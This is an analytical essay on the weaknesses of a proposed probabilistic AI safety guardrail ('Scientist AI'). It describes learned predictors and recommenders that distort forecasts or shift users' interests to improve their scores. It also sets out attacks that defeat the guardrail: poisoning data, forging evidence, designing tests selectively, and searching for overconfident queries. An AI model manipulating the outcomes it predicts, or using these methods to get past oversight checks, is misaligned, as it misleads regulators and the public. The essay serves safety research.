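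Evidence helps distinguish the two worlds if it is more probable in one than in the other. Proofs and computations can provide such evidence in mathematics and software, but nobody can prove from first principles that a compound is safe. To assess a compound's safety, the regulator needs direct measurements or reports from people the maker cannot influence.

Suppose a public laboratory that the maker cannot influence tests the compound, with the same damage rates as before (40% for harmful compounds and 10% for harmless ones). Eight clean results in a row would reduce the probability of harm from 53%, where even a million reports would leave it, to 3.4%.

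Forged metadata can remove that advantage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the maker controls what appears under the laboratory's name and publishes only clean results there. A run of clean results, however long, then favours harmlessness by at most 4.2 to 1, and the probability of harm cannot fall below 17.5%. A predictor that ignores this possibility gives the forged tests full weight.

The maker can remove the advantage without forging anything, by reporting results selectively. Even for a harmful compound, the maker can collect eight clean results by ordering about 13 tests on average and withholding the other results. A public register that lists each test before it starts would show that results are missing, if the maker cannot run unregistered tests.

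### Small errors in the model

In the table of posteriors, a one-point change in the prior chance of a common voice moves the posterior from 99.8% to 29.7%. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, proved that Bayesian methods can be far more sensitive than this in some settings. They call a method brittle if an arbitrarily small change to its model and prior can produce an arbitrarily large change in its conclusion.

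Total variation measures the size of a change to a model by the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and changed models give to any event. For almost any standard model of continuous quantities, changes within any set limit, however small, can produce posteriors that span the whole range of answers the original prior allowed, if the data are precise enough. This holds for any number of observations.

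A simplified case from the proof shows how this happens. Someone wants to estimate the average of an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, and observes a single value very close to 0.5. Model A has one adjustable parameter and gives an estimate of 0.5. Model B is the same, except that it makes values in a tiny gap around 0.5 a billion times less likely unless the parameter is at least 0.999. Before the observation, the two models agree on almost everything. But the observed value falls in the gap, so model B nearly rules out every parameter value below 0.999 and gives an estimate close to 1. A similar model would give an estimate close to 0.

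Owhadi and colleagues argue that any analysis of worst-case priors finds ones that depend on the data. This is their reply to the natural objection that nobody would build model B, whose gap sits exactly where the data fell. They also show that learning itself creates the sensitivity. In another example, the prior limits the average value of a certain probability to at most 0.5. They then require every candidate model's probability for the observed data to lie within a factor α of a reference value. At α = 1, all models fit the data equally well, so nothing can be learned from the data and the bound stays at 0.5. The bound rises to 0.8 at α = 2 and to 0.99 at α = 10.

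If an uncertainty factor γ instead applies separately to each of *n* data points, the bound is 1/(1 + γ<sup>−2*n*</sup>). With γ = 1.1, it is 0.87 after ten data points and above 0.999 after fifty. Extra data widen the range of possible conclusions because the small errors multiply. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the problem holds more generally and does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods.

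These theorems do not show that a real predictor would fail in this way. Owhadi and colleagues found that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. For example, suppose a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn from the bag lands heads ten times, the chance that it is the one that always lands heads is about 91%, and miscounting the coins by two hardly changes that. Scientist AI reasons about true-or-false statements, which resembles the finite case, but it has infinitely many of them, so neither result clearly applies.

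Even in a finite case, robustness means only that sufficiently small errors have small effects. In the ten-report example, a harmful compound would receive ten independent endorsements about six times in a million. An error of one in a thousand in the model of the reporters is more than 100 times larger than that probability.

An adversary makes such errors more serious. The theorems concern harmful changes to the model when the data is fixed, but an attacker has to take the model as it is and look for harmful data. If the predictor badly misjudges how often some kind of record occurs, an attacker who discovers the error can supply records of that kind.

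Owhadi and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- **Coarser models.** Simpler models with fewer details leave less room for brittleness. A predictor could count all ten reports as one, which gives a posterior of 21% whether or not they are coordinated. The price is that genuine confirmation no longer counts.
- **Coarser data.** Rounding observations to a fixed resolution makes it possible to construct robust priors, though the estimates may then never converge exactly on the truth.
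- **Posterior predictive checks.** The analyst generates artificial data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. If reporters are independent and right 70% of the time, all ten will call a harmless compound harmless only 2.8% of the time, so a check would flag the unanimous reports. It would miss a forger who planted three critical ones.

An approximate posterior may not be stable when later calculations use it as a prior, even if it is very close to the exact posterior in total variation. Closeness in relative entropy would give more protection, but approximation methods would have to meet that stricter standard.

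### Poisoning with true records

Recent attacks on Bayesian inference show that an adversary may need to alter only a few records to change the result of an ordinary statistical model. Carreau and colleagues used data from a trial of small business loans that covered 16,560 businesses in Mexico. The original analysis found no reliable effect on profits, with an average estimate of −4.71. By deleting or duplicating 20 observations (0.12% of the data), Carreau and colleagues moved the estimate to 6.28, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker would then have reason to expand the programme.

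Source labels would not have revealed the attack, because every record in the altered dataset described a real business. Removing duplicates is only a partial defence, because real datasets contain genuine duplicates and the attacker can rely on deletions alone. The attacker also may not need to know the prior. When Carreau and colleagues attacked a model of Boston house prices, they altered similar records under two different priors.

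Naveiro and colleagues attacked a decision about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. A regulator has to decide whether to order work to reduce radon in a new home in Lake County, Minnesota. The work costs 2,000. Under a model that used measurements from 919 homes in 85 counties, the expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188, so the regulator should order the work. Deleting seven of the measurements lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision.

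None of the seven homes was in Lake County. The model shares information between counties to help estimate values for those with few measurements, and the attack worked through this sharing. Protecting the evidence about one compound may therefore not be enough if a predictor also uses what it has learned about similar compounds. Naveiro and colleagues chose a county where the original decision was fairly close, and changing a clearer decision would probably take more deletions.

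In another experiment, Naveiro and colleagues used 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse, which suggested that frequently flooded land contained more zinc. Deleting 20 samples reduced the estimated effect from 0.42 to 0.05 and left its direction uncertain. The deleted samples were spread along the river and were not simply the most extreme ones, so a search for outliers might not have found them. The attack worked much less well when the researchers instead deleted the 20 samples that individually most supported the effect.

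An attacker can also target the predictor's confidence. In a simulated regression, Naveiro and colleagues made the posterior variance more than ten times larger while barely moving the average. If a guardrail refuses to act under uncertainty, an attacker could use this method to keep a safe product off the market without planting any claim that it is dangerous.

Some Bayesian defences include a model of the attacker, but Naveiro and colleagues note that these deal with inputs manipulated after training, and name poisoning as the natural next step. Such a defence would need a prior for how likely each attack is, and in the ten-report example, changing that prior alone moved the answer from 99.8% to 12.2%.

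## Whether calibration survives an adversary

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose relies on calibrated probabilities. Statisticians have studied since the 1980s whether a forecaster can guarantee calibration, and the answer depends on who controls the outcomes and how much they can see.

### A Bayesian expects to be calibrated

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved that a coherent Bayesian, a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, expects to be calibrated. Suppose that each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, then learns whether it rained. A checker picks a set of days, using anything known before each day's outcome, including the forecast. If the set grows without end, the forecaster is certain that the gap between the average forecast for those days and the share of them with rain will shrink to zero. In ordinary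 calibration, the checker picks the days with forecasts near a given value, such as 30%.

This certainty holds only under the forecaster's own probabilities. Suppose that each day the forecaster names a temperature it thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. Under the forecaster's probabilities, these outcomes were independent fair coin tosses, so a coherent forecaster has to attribute the run to chance. Dawid thought no realistic forecaster would be so confident, and saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence.

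A predictor trained on forged toxicology reports is in the same position. Its posterior implies that one in 100 of the compounds it rates at 1% will be harmful, but the forgeries produced that posterior.

Dawid also described when a Bayesian's forecasts will actually be calibrated. If an objective process generates the data, the forecaster's model includes that process, and the data can identify it, the forecasts will almost certainly become calibrated. When an adversary writes some of the records, the model must also include the adversary's behaviour, as it must for the Bayesian harm bounds.

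Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that a Bayesian who knows all previous outcomes always expects to be calibrated, but one without this feedback expects it only under further conditions. Regulators often lack such feedback, since a compound's harm may take decades to appear and its maker may be the one reporting it.

### An adversary who reacts to the forecast

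Dawid left open whether some Bayesian could be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, which he called "doubtful although not impossible". Oakes (1985) proved that it is impossible in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. In his construction, the true chance of rain depends on the forecast and never equals it. After a forecast of 30%, for example, the chance of rain is 80%.

Dawid gave a simpler version the same year, in which it rains if the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Every day with a forecast of 70%, for example, is dry. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, note that the calibration error against this rule is always at least 50 percentage points.

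A manufacturer controls its product in a way that no one controls the rain, so it could switch to a cheaper, toxic ingredient whenever the regulator's predictor rates the product as safe.

### Randomizing the forecast

Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), showed that a forecaster can stay calibrated against any adversary by drawing its forecasts partly at random. Their later survey, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), gives a short proof based on a game:

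1. Suppose the adversary had to announce its strategy first, including the probabilities with which it would choose each outcome. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest 1/*k*. Over enough days its calibration score would stay below 1/*k*.
2. The minimax theorem for two-player games implies that the order of announcement doesn't matter if both players may randomize.
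3. So some random forecasting strategy does equally well against every adversary, without any announcement.

The adversary may know the forecasting method and every past forecast and outcome, but it must choose each round's outcome before seeing the number the forecaster has drawn for that round.

Researchers measure how far a forecaster falls short of this guarantee by its total calibration error over *T* forecasts. For each probability *p* the forecaster uses, they take the gap between the number of events that happened and the number *p* implies, then add up the gaps. Foster and Vohra's result gives a total of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, which nobody improved for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T<sup>2/3</sup> Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, reduced the exponent by an unspecified amount and proved that an adversary can force an error of order *T*<sup>0.54389</sup>.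 In July 2026, *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T<sup>2/3−ε</sup>) Error Bound* gave a forecaster that beats the old exponent and runs in a practical amount of time. The best explicit exponent is 0.662942288, which Dai and Fishelson proved in October 2026 in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T<sup>2/3</sup>*.

Foster and Hart proved that a forecaster with no randomness can guarantee smooth calibration, a weaker form of calibration, against any adversary, even one that sees each forecast in advance. Ordinary calibration treats forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% as unrelated, while smooth calibration groups nearby forecasts together. For example, if an adversary makes it rain only when the forecast is below 50%, the forecaster can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%. It will then rain on half the days, and all the forecasts will be close to 50%.

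The best rate for smooth calibration is now known. In *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, Ji and Gu (2026) proved in November that an adversary can always force an error of order √*T*, which matches what forecasters can achieve. An adversary that knows the forecasting method can do this even by fixing all the outcomes beforehand, which puts it closer to the position of someone who plants records before training begins.

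| | Order of total error | For a million forecasts, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration, Foster and Vohra's guarantee | *T*<sup>2/3</sup> | 10,000 |
| Ordinary calibration, Dai and Fishelson's guarantee | *T*<sup>0.662942288</sup> | 9,500 |
| Ordinary calibration, error an adversary can force (Dagan and colleagues) | *T*<sup>0.54389</sup> | 1,830 |
| Smooth calibration, best possible (Ji and Gu) | *T*<sup>1/2</sup> | 1,000 |

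A total error of 10,000 over a million forecasts averages one percentage point per forecast, so calibration against an adversary is practical for yes-or-no events. Calibration is harder when each forecast covers many possible outcomes. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) proves that the number of rounds required grows as a power of the number of outcomes, and that the exponent rises as the permitted error shrinks.

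These guarantees don't transfer easily to Scientist AI. The forecasters in the theorems are given each outcome and adjust before the next round, whereas a trained network stays the same until the next training run. If the network gives products of some class a 2% chance of being toxic and the manufacturers then make all of them toxic, it will keep answering 2%. Bengio and colleagues also define their predictor as a function whose output depends only on the query, so anyone with access to it can learn its answer before acting.

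Smooth calibration is also poorly suited to a guardrail with a fixed limit. Suppose a predictor gives each of 1,000 compounds a 4.9% chance of being harmful and each of another 1,000 a 5.1% chance, and that 8% of the first group and 2% of the second are harmful. Across both groups, 5% are harmful, so the forecasts are smoothly calibrated. But a guardrail with a 5% limit releases the more dangerous group and blocks the safer one.

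### Passing a test without knowing anything

If an ignorant forecaster can guarantee calibration, good calibration is weak evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasts for a place where wet and dry days alternate. One gives a 100% chance of rain on wet days and 0% on dry days, and the other gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, although the first is always right and the second gives no useful information about tomorrow.

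A stricter test could check whether forecasts miss patterns. If the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days taken separately. It fails on days that follow two dry ones, because those are always wet. But Foster and Vohra's survey reports that a forecaster can pass any countable list of such checks, including the list of every check a computer could carry out.

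*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) showed that the problem extends well beyond calibration, to any test that gives its verdict after a fixed number of rounds and gives an expert who knows the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Someone who knows nothing about the process can produce forecasts that also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever happens. The proof uses the same kind of game. If the adversary picks a process by lottery, that lottery is itself a process, and a forecaster who knew it could pass. By the minimax theorem, there is then a random strategy that passes without this knowledge. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a random mixture of good tests is itself a good test.

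There are several ways around this result:

- Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, note that some tests can't be passed in ignorance, but that these must use contingent predictions, such as what the expert would forecast if events took a different course.
- Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Comparative testing of experts*, prove that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed.
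- Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, construct a test that an ignorant expert can't manipulate, for data whose order carries no information.

Auditors can give a copy of an AI predictor thousands of invented histories, which makes it easier to test this way than a human expert. They could also compare the regulator's predictor with one trained on separately collected data. In both tests, the outcomes used for scoring must be genuine.

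### Questions about the forecaster's own answer

An adversary can also build Dawid's rule into a question. Suppose someone asks a predictor, "Will your answer to this question be below 50%?" If it answers 40%, the correct answer is yes, and it should have said 100%. If it answers 60%, the correct answer is no, and it should have said 0%.

Logical inductors, introduced in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016), deal with a version of this problem. These algorithms assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Each probability works like the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

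Suppose traders can bet each day on a new statement, "today's price of this statement is below 0.5". If the price stayed at 0.45, every statement would be true, and a trader could profit by buying shares at 0.45 that pay 1. If it stayed at 0.55, every statement would be false, and a trader could profit by selling. The price therefore has to approach 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any threshold *p*, the price converges to *p*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares these statements to the paradox of the unexpected hanging, in which a prisoner learns that he will be executed on a day when he does not expect it.

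This is a good solution to the paradox, but it guarantees nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on the 23rd day, and it would still satisfy the definition. An adversary who needs only one wrong answer could get it without contradicting any of the theorems.

Bengio and colleagues limit self-reference by building their formal language in levels, so that a statement about a released answer can refer only to answers to questions from lower levels. In ordinary English, someone can get around this by asking whether "the first answer released on 1 March" will be below 50%, and making that the first question answered that day. No answer is then consistent with its own release. The scaffold can choose the least inconsistent answer, here 50%, but releasing it makes the statement false, so the answer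 is still off by 50 percentage points.

Questions about the posterior itself are less troublesome because the prior and the dataset determine *P<sub>n</sub>*. A statement such as "*P<sub>n</sub>* gives this compound less than a 5% chance of being harmful" is therefore either true or false, even if nobody can compute which.

### Failures that disappear in the average

Suppose a predictor answers a million queries. On 5,000 of them it gives a 1% probability of harm, and harm follows every time. Its other answers are perfectly calibrated. The error is 99 percentage points on 0.5% of the queries, so the average calibration error is about half a percentage point. An auditor who accepts an average error of one percentage point would approve this predictor, even though its guardrail had let through 5,000 harmful products.

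A predictor can have zero calibration error and still be wrong about every product a company sells. Suppose it gives each of 100,000 products a 1% chance of being harmful, and exactly 1,000 of them are. Its calibration is perfect even if those 1,000 are all the products one company sells.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, addresses this by requiring calibration within many overlapping groups as well as overall. An auditing program searches for a group and a forecast level where the average forecast is wrong, corrects those forecasts, and repeats the search. Each correction reduces the predictor's average squared error, so the process eventually stops. In the example, auditing by manufacturer would raise the forecasts for the company's 1,000 products from 1% to 100% and lower the rest to 0%.

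This works only if the audit includes the right group. A company could sell through dozens of subsidiaries so that no group in the audit contains all its products. Small groups may also have too few outcomes to tell a bad forecast from bad luck, and a new compound has none. The audit also can't help if the company reports its own safety outcomes.

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single probability. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 past compounds whose effects are known. For each one, it scores how strongly the model supported the correct answer. It then sets a threshold at about the 100th-lowest score, so that roughly 90% of correct answers reach it. For a new compound, the set contains every answer whose score reaches the threshold. If the new compound comes from the same source as the old ones, the set will contain the correct answer about 90% of the time.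 When the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", the regulator knows the evidence is inconclusive.

An attacker can tamper with the 1,000 past cases to raise the threshold, which removes correct answers from the sets. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) counters this with a threshold low enough to preserve the guarantee if the attacker has altered at most *k* cases. In the simplest version, a regulator who fears 20 altered cases would use the 80th-lowest score instead of the 100th. The attacker can have raised at most 20 of the 100 lowest scores, so the new threshold can't be higher than the one the unaltered cases would have given. The lower threshold produces larger sets and more inconclusive answers.

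*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) also covers poisoned training data. Its method divides the past cases into parts, builds a prediction set from each, and keeps the answers that appear in enough of the sets. Suppose an answer must appear in more than 80 of 100 sets to be kept, and is certain to appear in 95 despite the poisoned training data. An attacker would then have to tamper with at least 15 past cases to remove it.

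These methods protect the stated coverage, but coverage is also an average. With 90% coverage, the correct answer may be missing for one compound in ten, and an attacker only needs its own compounds to be among them.

### Steering a calibrated reasoner

Someone who designs the evidence can manipulate even a perfectly calibrated predictor. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and can choose how to investigate, but is legally required to report every result truthfully.

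With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect one, the judge convicts 30 of every 100 defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how it works and correctly gives each flagged defendant a 50% probability of guilt. The judge then convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, although only 30 are guilty.

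The maker of a range of compounds can do the same to a guardrail. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 compounds are harmful, and the guardrail blocks any compound with a probability of harm above 5%. Without evidence, each compound has a 10% probability of harm, so the guardrail blocks them all. The maker designs a test that all the harmless compounds and 47 of the harmful ones pass. A predictor that accounts for these pass rates gives each of the 947 passing compounds a probability of harm just under 5%. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, but the guardrail releases all 947 compounds, including the 47 harmful ones.

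Calibration limits the damage here. As long as the predictor has accurate information about how the test works, no more than 5% of the compounds the maker gets released can be harmful, however the maker designs the test. Lowering the limit to 1% would reduce the number of harmful compounds released from 47 to 9. A maker that hides the design or withholds results can do much more damage, as in the earlier case where it submitted only its 12 clean studies out of 20. A regulator therefore gains a lot from learning how a company chose its tests, and even more from choosing the tests itself.

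### Epistemic caution and the choice of queries

LawZero's researchers have their own guarantee against confident mistakes, which they call epistemic caution. It covers cases where the predictor is much more confident than *P<sub>n</sub>*. Given a tolerance ρ, the predictor fails on a query if it answers below ρ/2 when *P<sub>n</sub>* is above ρ, or above 1 − ρ/2 when *P<sub>n</sub>* is below 1 − ρ. For example, if ρ is 10% and *P<sub>n</sub>* is 12%, an answer of 4% is a failure but an answer of 6% is not.

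Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of deployment queries with such failures shrinks to zero as training continues. They assume most of what the proof needs, which is that gaps of any fixed size between the predictor and *P<sub>n</sub>* become rare over the queries the system will receive. The result follows because every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training the predictor may still be overconfident on unusual queries, and they recommend extra margins where safety is critical.

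This is reassuring for ordinary users. If one query in 100,000 produces a failure, a service that answers a million queries will produce about ten failures, probably on unrelated subjects. But a company that can test the predictor privately could search for one of those queries and word its application to match. The predictor would then fail on that application, despite its low average failure rate. More training makes the search harder, but the theorem doesn't limit the search's chance of success, because the company chooses its query after seeing the trained predictor. Bengio and colleagues place adversarial queries outside the scope of their argument.

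An operator can make this attack harder by limiting how often outsiders may query the predictor and by having the regulator write the questions. Neither measure helps against planted evidence, because epistemic caution compares the predictor only with *P<sub>n</sub>*, which that evidence has already shifted.

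## Predictions that change what they predict

When a bank rates a loan applicant as risky, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions. A prediction is performative if announcing it changes the probability of what it predicts. Traffic forecasts, crime maps and share-price predictions all do this. A manufacturer that switches to a toxic ingredient after getting a safe rating exploits this effect, but the effect also occurs when everyone acts in good faith and every record is genuine.

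Consider a forecast that the regulator publishes, the probability that the compound's maker will withdraw it from sale within a year. Shops and insurers read the figure, and a high one makes some of them drop the compound. If the published probability is *p*, the actual probability of withdrawal becomes

0.2 + 0.6*p*.

A forecast of 0% therefore leads to a 20% chance of withdrawal, and a forecast of 100% leads to an 80% chance. The number 0.6 measures how strongly people react.

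### Forecasts that come true once announced

A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have read it and acted on it. In the withdrawal example this requires *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, so the only fixed point is 50%. Any other forecast will be wrong once it is announced. If the regulator announces 90%, the chance of withdrawal is 74%.

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public forecast exists whenever people's reactions to it are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Some economists and philosophers had concluded from such reactions that nobody could correctly predict social events in public. When the forecast is a single probability, the actual probability can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. If it changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, it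 must equal the forecast at some point. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts over many outcomes.

Without continuity there may be no fixed point, as in Dawid's example of rain that falls only if the forecast is below 50%. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), the 1954 work helped start a revolution in economic theory but had little influence on statistics and machine learning, whose basic theory continued to assume that predictions can't affect the data.

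There may also be several fixed points. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, by Jobst Heitzig, describes a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 10% scares them off and comes true, while a forecast of 90% brings in money and also comes true. A forecast of 80% is correct too, but it is unstable, because near 80% each extra point in the forecast raises the chance of success by about 1.17 points, so small errors grow. Near 10% and 90%, each extra point raises the chance by only about 0.49 and 0.79 points respectively, so small errors shrink.

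All three answers are honest, and the founder's question gives no reason to prefer one over another. Whichever answer the predictor gives will help determine whether her company survives.

### Why the usual scores reward distortion

Squared loss, a common proper scoring rule, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the withdrawal example, the honest forecast has the highest expected loss.

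| Announced probability | Actual probability of withdrawal | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% (fixed point) | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.218 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

An event with a 50% chance is the hardest kind to forecast. Announcing 0% or 100% makes the forecast wrong by 20 percentage points, but it also makes the event more predictable, which reduces the predictor's loss by more than the error adds. A predictor that chose its answers to minimise this loss would announce one of the extremes.

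Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem can arise under every strictly proper scoring rule. For each rule, they construct a case in which another forecast scores better than the only fixed point. If the reaction to the forecast is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, excluding forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

Weaker reactions produce smaller distortions. If the actual probability is 0.6 + 0.2*p*, the fixed point is 75%, but the best-scoring forecast is about 83%, which leads to an actual probability of about 77%. For yes-or-no events under the quadratic rule, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound limits the error to the strength of the reaction times the forecast's distance from 50%. Here the bound is 0.2 × 33 points, or just under 7 points, which equals the actual error.

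They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear reactions. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.100 away from the resulting probabilities, roughly the distance produced by moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another, and 0.152 away from the fixed point. These are toy models, and nobody knows how strongly real events would react to a trusted AI predictor, but the simulations show that sizeable errors can occur without unusual circumstances.

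For a yes-or-no question, a different scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer likes, but it makes the stakes extremely uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. They prove that no proper scoring rule can bring the forecast arbitrarily close to honest when there are three or more outcomes.

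Even a rule that produced only fixed points would favour some over others. The expected squared loss of an honest forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the startup's 10% and 90% forecasts and 0.16 for its 80% forecast. A predictor scored this way would be indifferent between near-certain failure and near-certain success if both were equally easy to predict.

### Retraining on past outcomes

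Developers usually train predictors on events that have already happened. Training then scores every candidate forecast against the same record, so none can score better by changing the event. If the regulator announces 90% for many similar compounds, their makers withdraw 74% of them, and a predictor retrained on those outcomes announces 74%. Further rounds of retraining produce forecasts of 64.4%, 58.6% and 55.2%, with each round removing 40% of the remaining distance to 50%.

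Perdomo and colleagues give the exact condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable point:

ε < γ/β.

- ε limits how far the outcomes shift when the predictor's parameters change by one unit. In the withdrawal example the only parameter is the forecast itself, and ε is 0.6.
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward. A larger γ makes departures from the best forecast more costly.
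- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the forecast or the outcome changes.

For squared loss, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. The theorem guarantees that a forecast starting at 90% will be within one percentage point of the fixed point after ten rounds, though here it takes only eight. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. In Dawid's example, the forecasts alternate forever between 100% and 0%.

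With finite samples, the condition tightens to ε < γ/(2β), which here means ε < 0.5, so the finite-sample version of the theorem doesn't cover the withdrawal example. The theorem also doesn't cover large neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their weights. It shows how retraining can lead to honest forecasts, but it doesn't guarantee that Scientist AI would reach them.

Retraining can also converge to an honest forecast that scores badly. In the withdrawal example it ends at 50%, the forecast with the highest loss in the table. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) reports a similar example in which retraining ends at the worst point whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. For squared loss, 0.6 lies in that range. A developer who judged the predictor only by its losses after deployment would think retraining had made it worse, and might be tempted to "fix" it.

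### How an adversary can use the reaction

A rival of the compound's maker pays for a campaign that makes withdrawal 10 percentage points more likely, whatever the forecast. The actual probability of withdrawal is now 0.3 + 0.6*p*, and the fixed point moves from 50% to 75%. If the regulator had kept its forecast at 50%, the campaign would have raised the probability only to 60%. The other 15 points come from shops and insurers reacting to a forecast that correctly accounted for the campaign.

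This attack uses no false records, and the new forecast is perfectly accurate. In general, the predictor multiplies such a push by 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the strength of the reaction, so the factor is 2.5 when *s* is 0.6 and 10 when *s* is 0.9. A predictor that people trust more is therefore more useful to anyone who can push the events it forecasts.

The rival may find it easier to plant records that falsely indicate the extra 10 points. The predictor then announces a 75% chance of withdrawal, and the announcement raises the actual chance to 65%. Someone who compared the forecast with later outcomes would find an error of 10 points, but the forgery has raised the chance of withdrawal by 15.

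Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same predictor always produces the same outcomes, but an adversary can break this assumption. If the rival runs its campaign only every other year and the regulator retrains annually on the latest outcomes, the forecasts settle into a cycle that further retraining doesn't correct. They are about 6 points too low in campaign years and 6 points too high in the others.

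Some people react to predictions by changing the predictor's inputs. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who adjust details such as their number of credit lines to look safer, while their real risk of default stays the same. If applicants react weakly enough, a bank that repeatedly retrains its predictor ends up close to the best rule it could have chosen by anticipating their reactions. This is encouraging for a regulator whose applicants gradually adjust their submissions, but it offers less protection against a company that behaves normally through many rounds of retraining and then cheats once.

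### Learners that shift their own data

The incentive to distort is harmless as long as training doesn't reinforce it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested how easily a change to the training method can make this incentive influence a model's behavior.

In one test, a learner had to guess two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But whenever its guess for the second number exceeded 0.5, the first number stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. So a learner could accept a worse score now to get a better one later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient training didn't do this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations,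 the learners often raised their second guess, even though the loss hadn't changed and nobody had told them to influence anything.

Krueger and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that the problem grows as recommenders become more accurate. To counter it, the researchers rotated the copies between environments, so that one copy's investment benefited another. Rotation worked well in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

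The same selection effect would occur in the withdrawal example. If a developer deployed two predictors, each on 1,000 separate compounds, and one always announced 50% while the other always announced 100%, the second would almost certainly have the lower squared loss. A developer who kept the second would have selected for distortion. Consequence-invariant training does not allow this kind of selection.

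Another of Krueger and colleagues' results suggests that banning such selection isn't always enough. They tested Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, with no population and with rewards only for immediate results. In three of five runs, 80–90% of its choices were an action whose benefit came only in the following round. It usually repeated its previous action, so the data it produced led it to wrongly credit the current action with the earlier one's benefit.

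*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists further ways in which a predictor might come to exploit its influence. It might search over possible answers for the one with the best expected score, or economic competition might favour predictors that do. It might also learn from purely historical data and then generalise badly once its answers have effects. This last possibility is relevant to Scientist AI, which would train on a fixed dataset. On past events, "report what will happen" and "report whatever will turn out most accurate" give the same answers, so the data alone can't distinguish the two rules. Training would not favour the second rule, but ruling it out requires training questions on which the two rules give different answers.

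### Answering as if nobody will read the answer

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle, which always gives the forecast that would be best if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a separate subsystem occasionally erases the answer before users see it, and the design uses these erasures to make the oracle answer this way. An unread answer can't influence anyone, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers. In a variant from the 2021 paper, erasures happen only inside the world model that the system uses for planning, so users never lose a real answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry.

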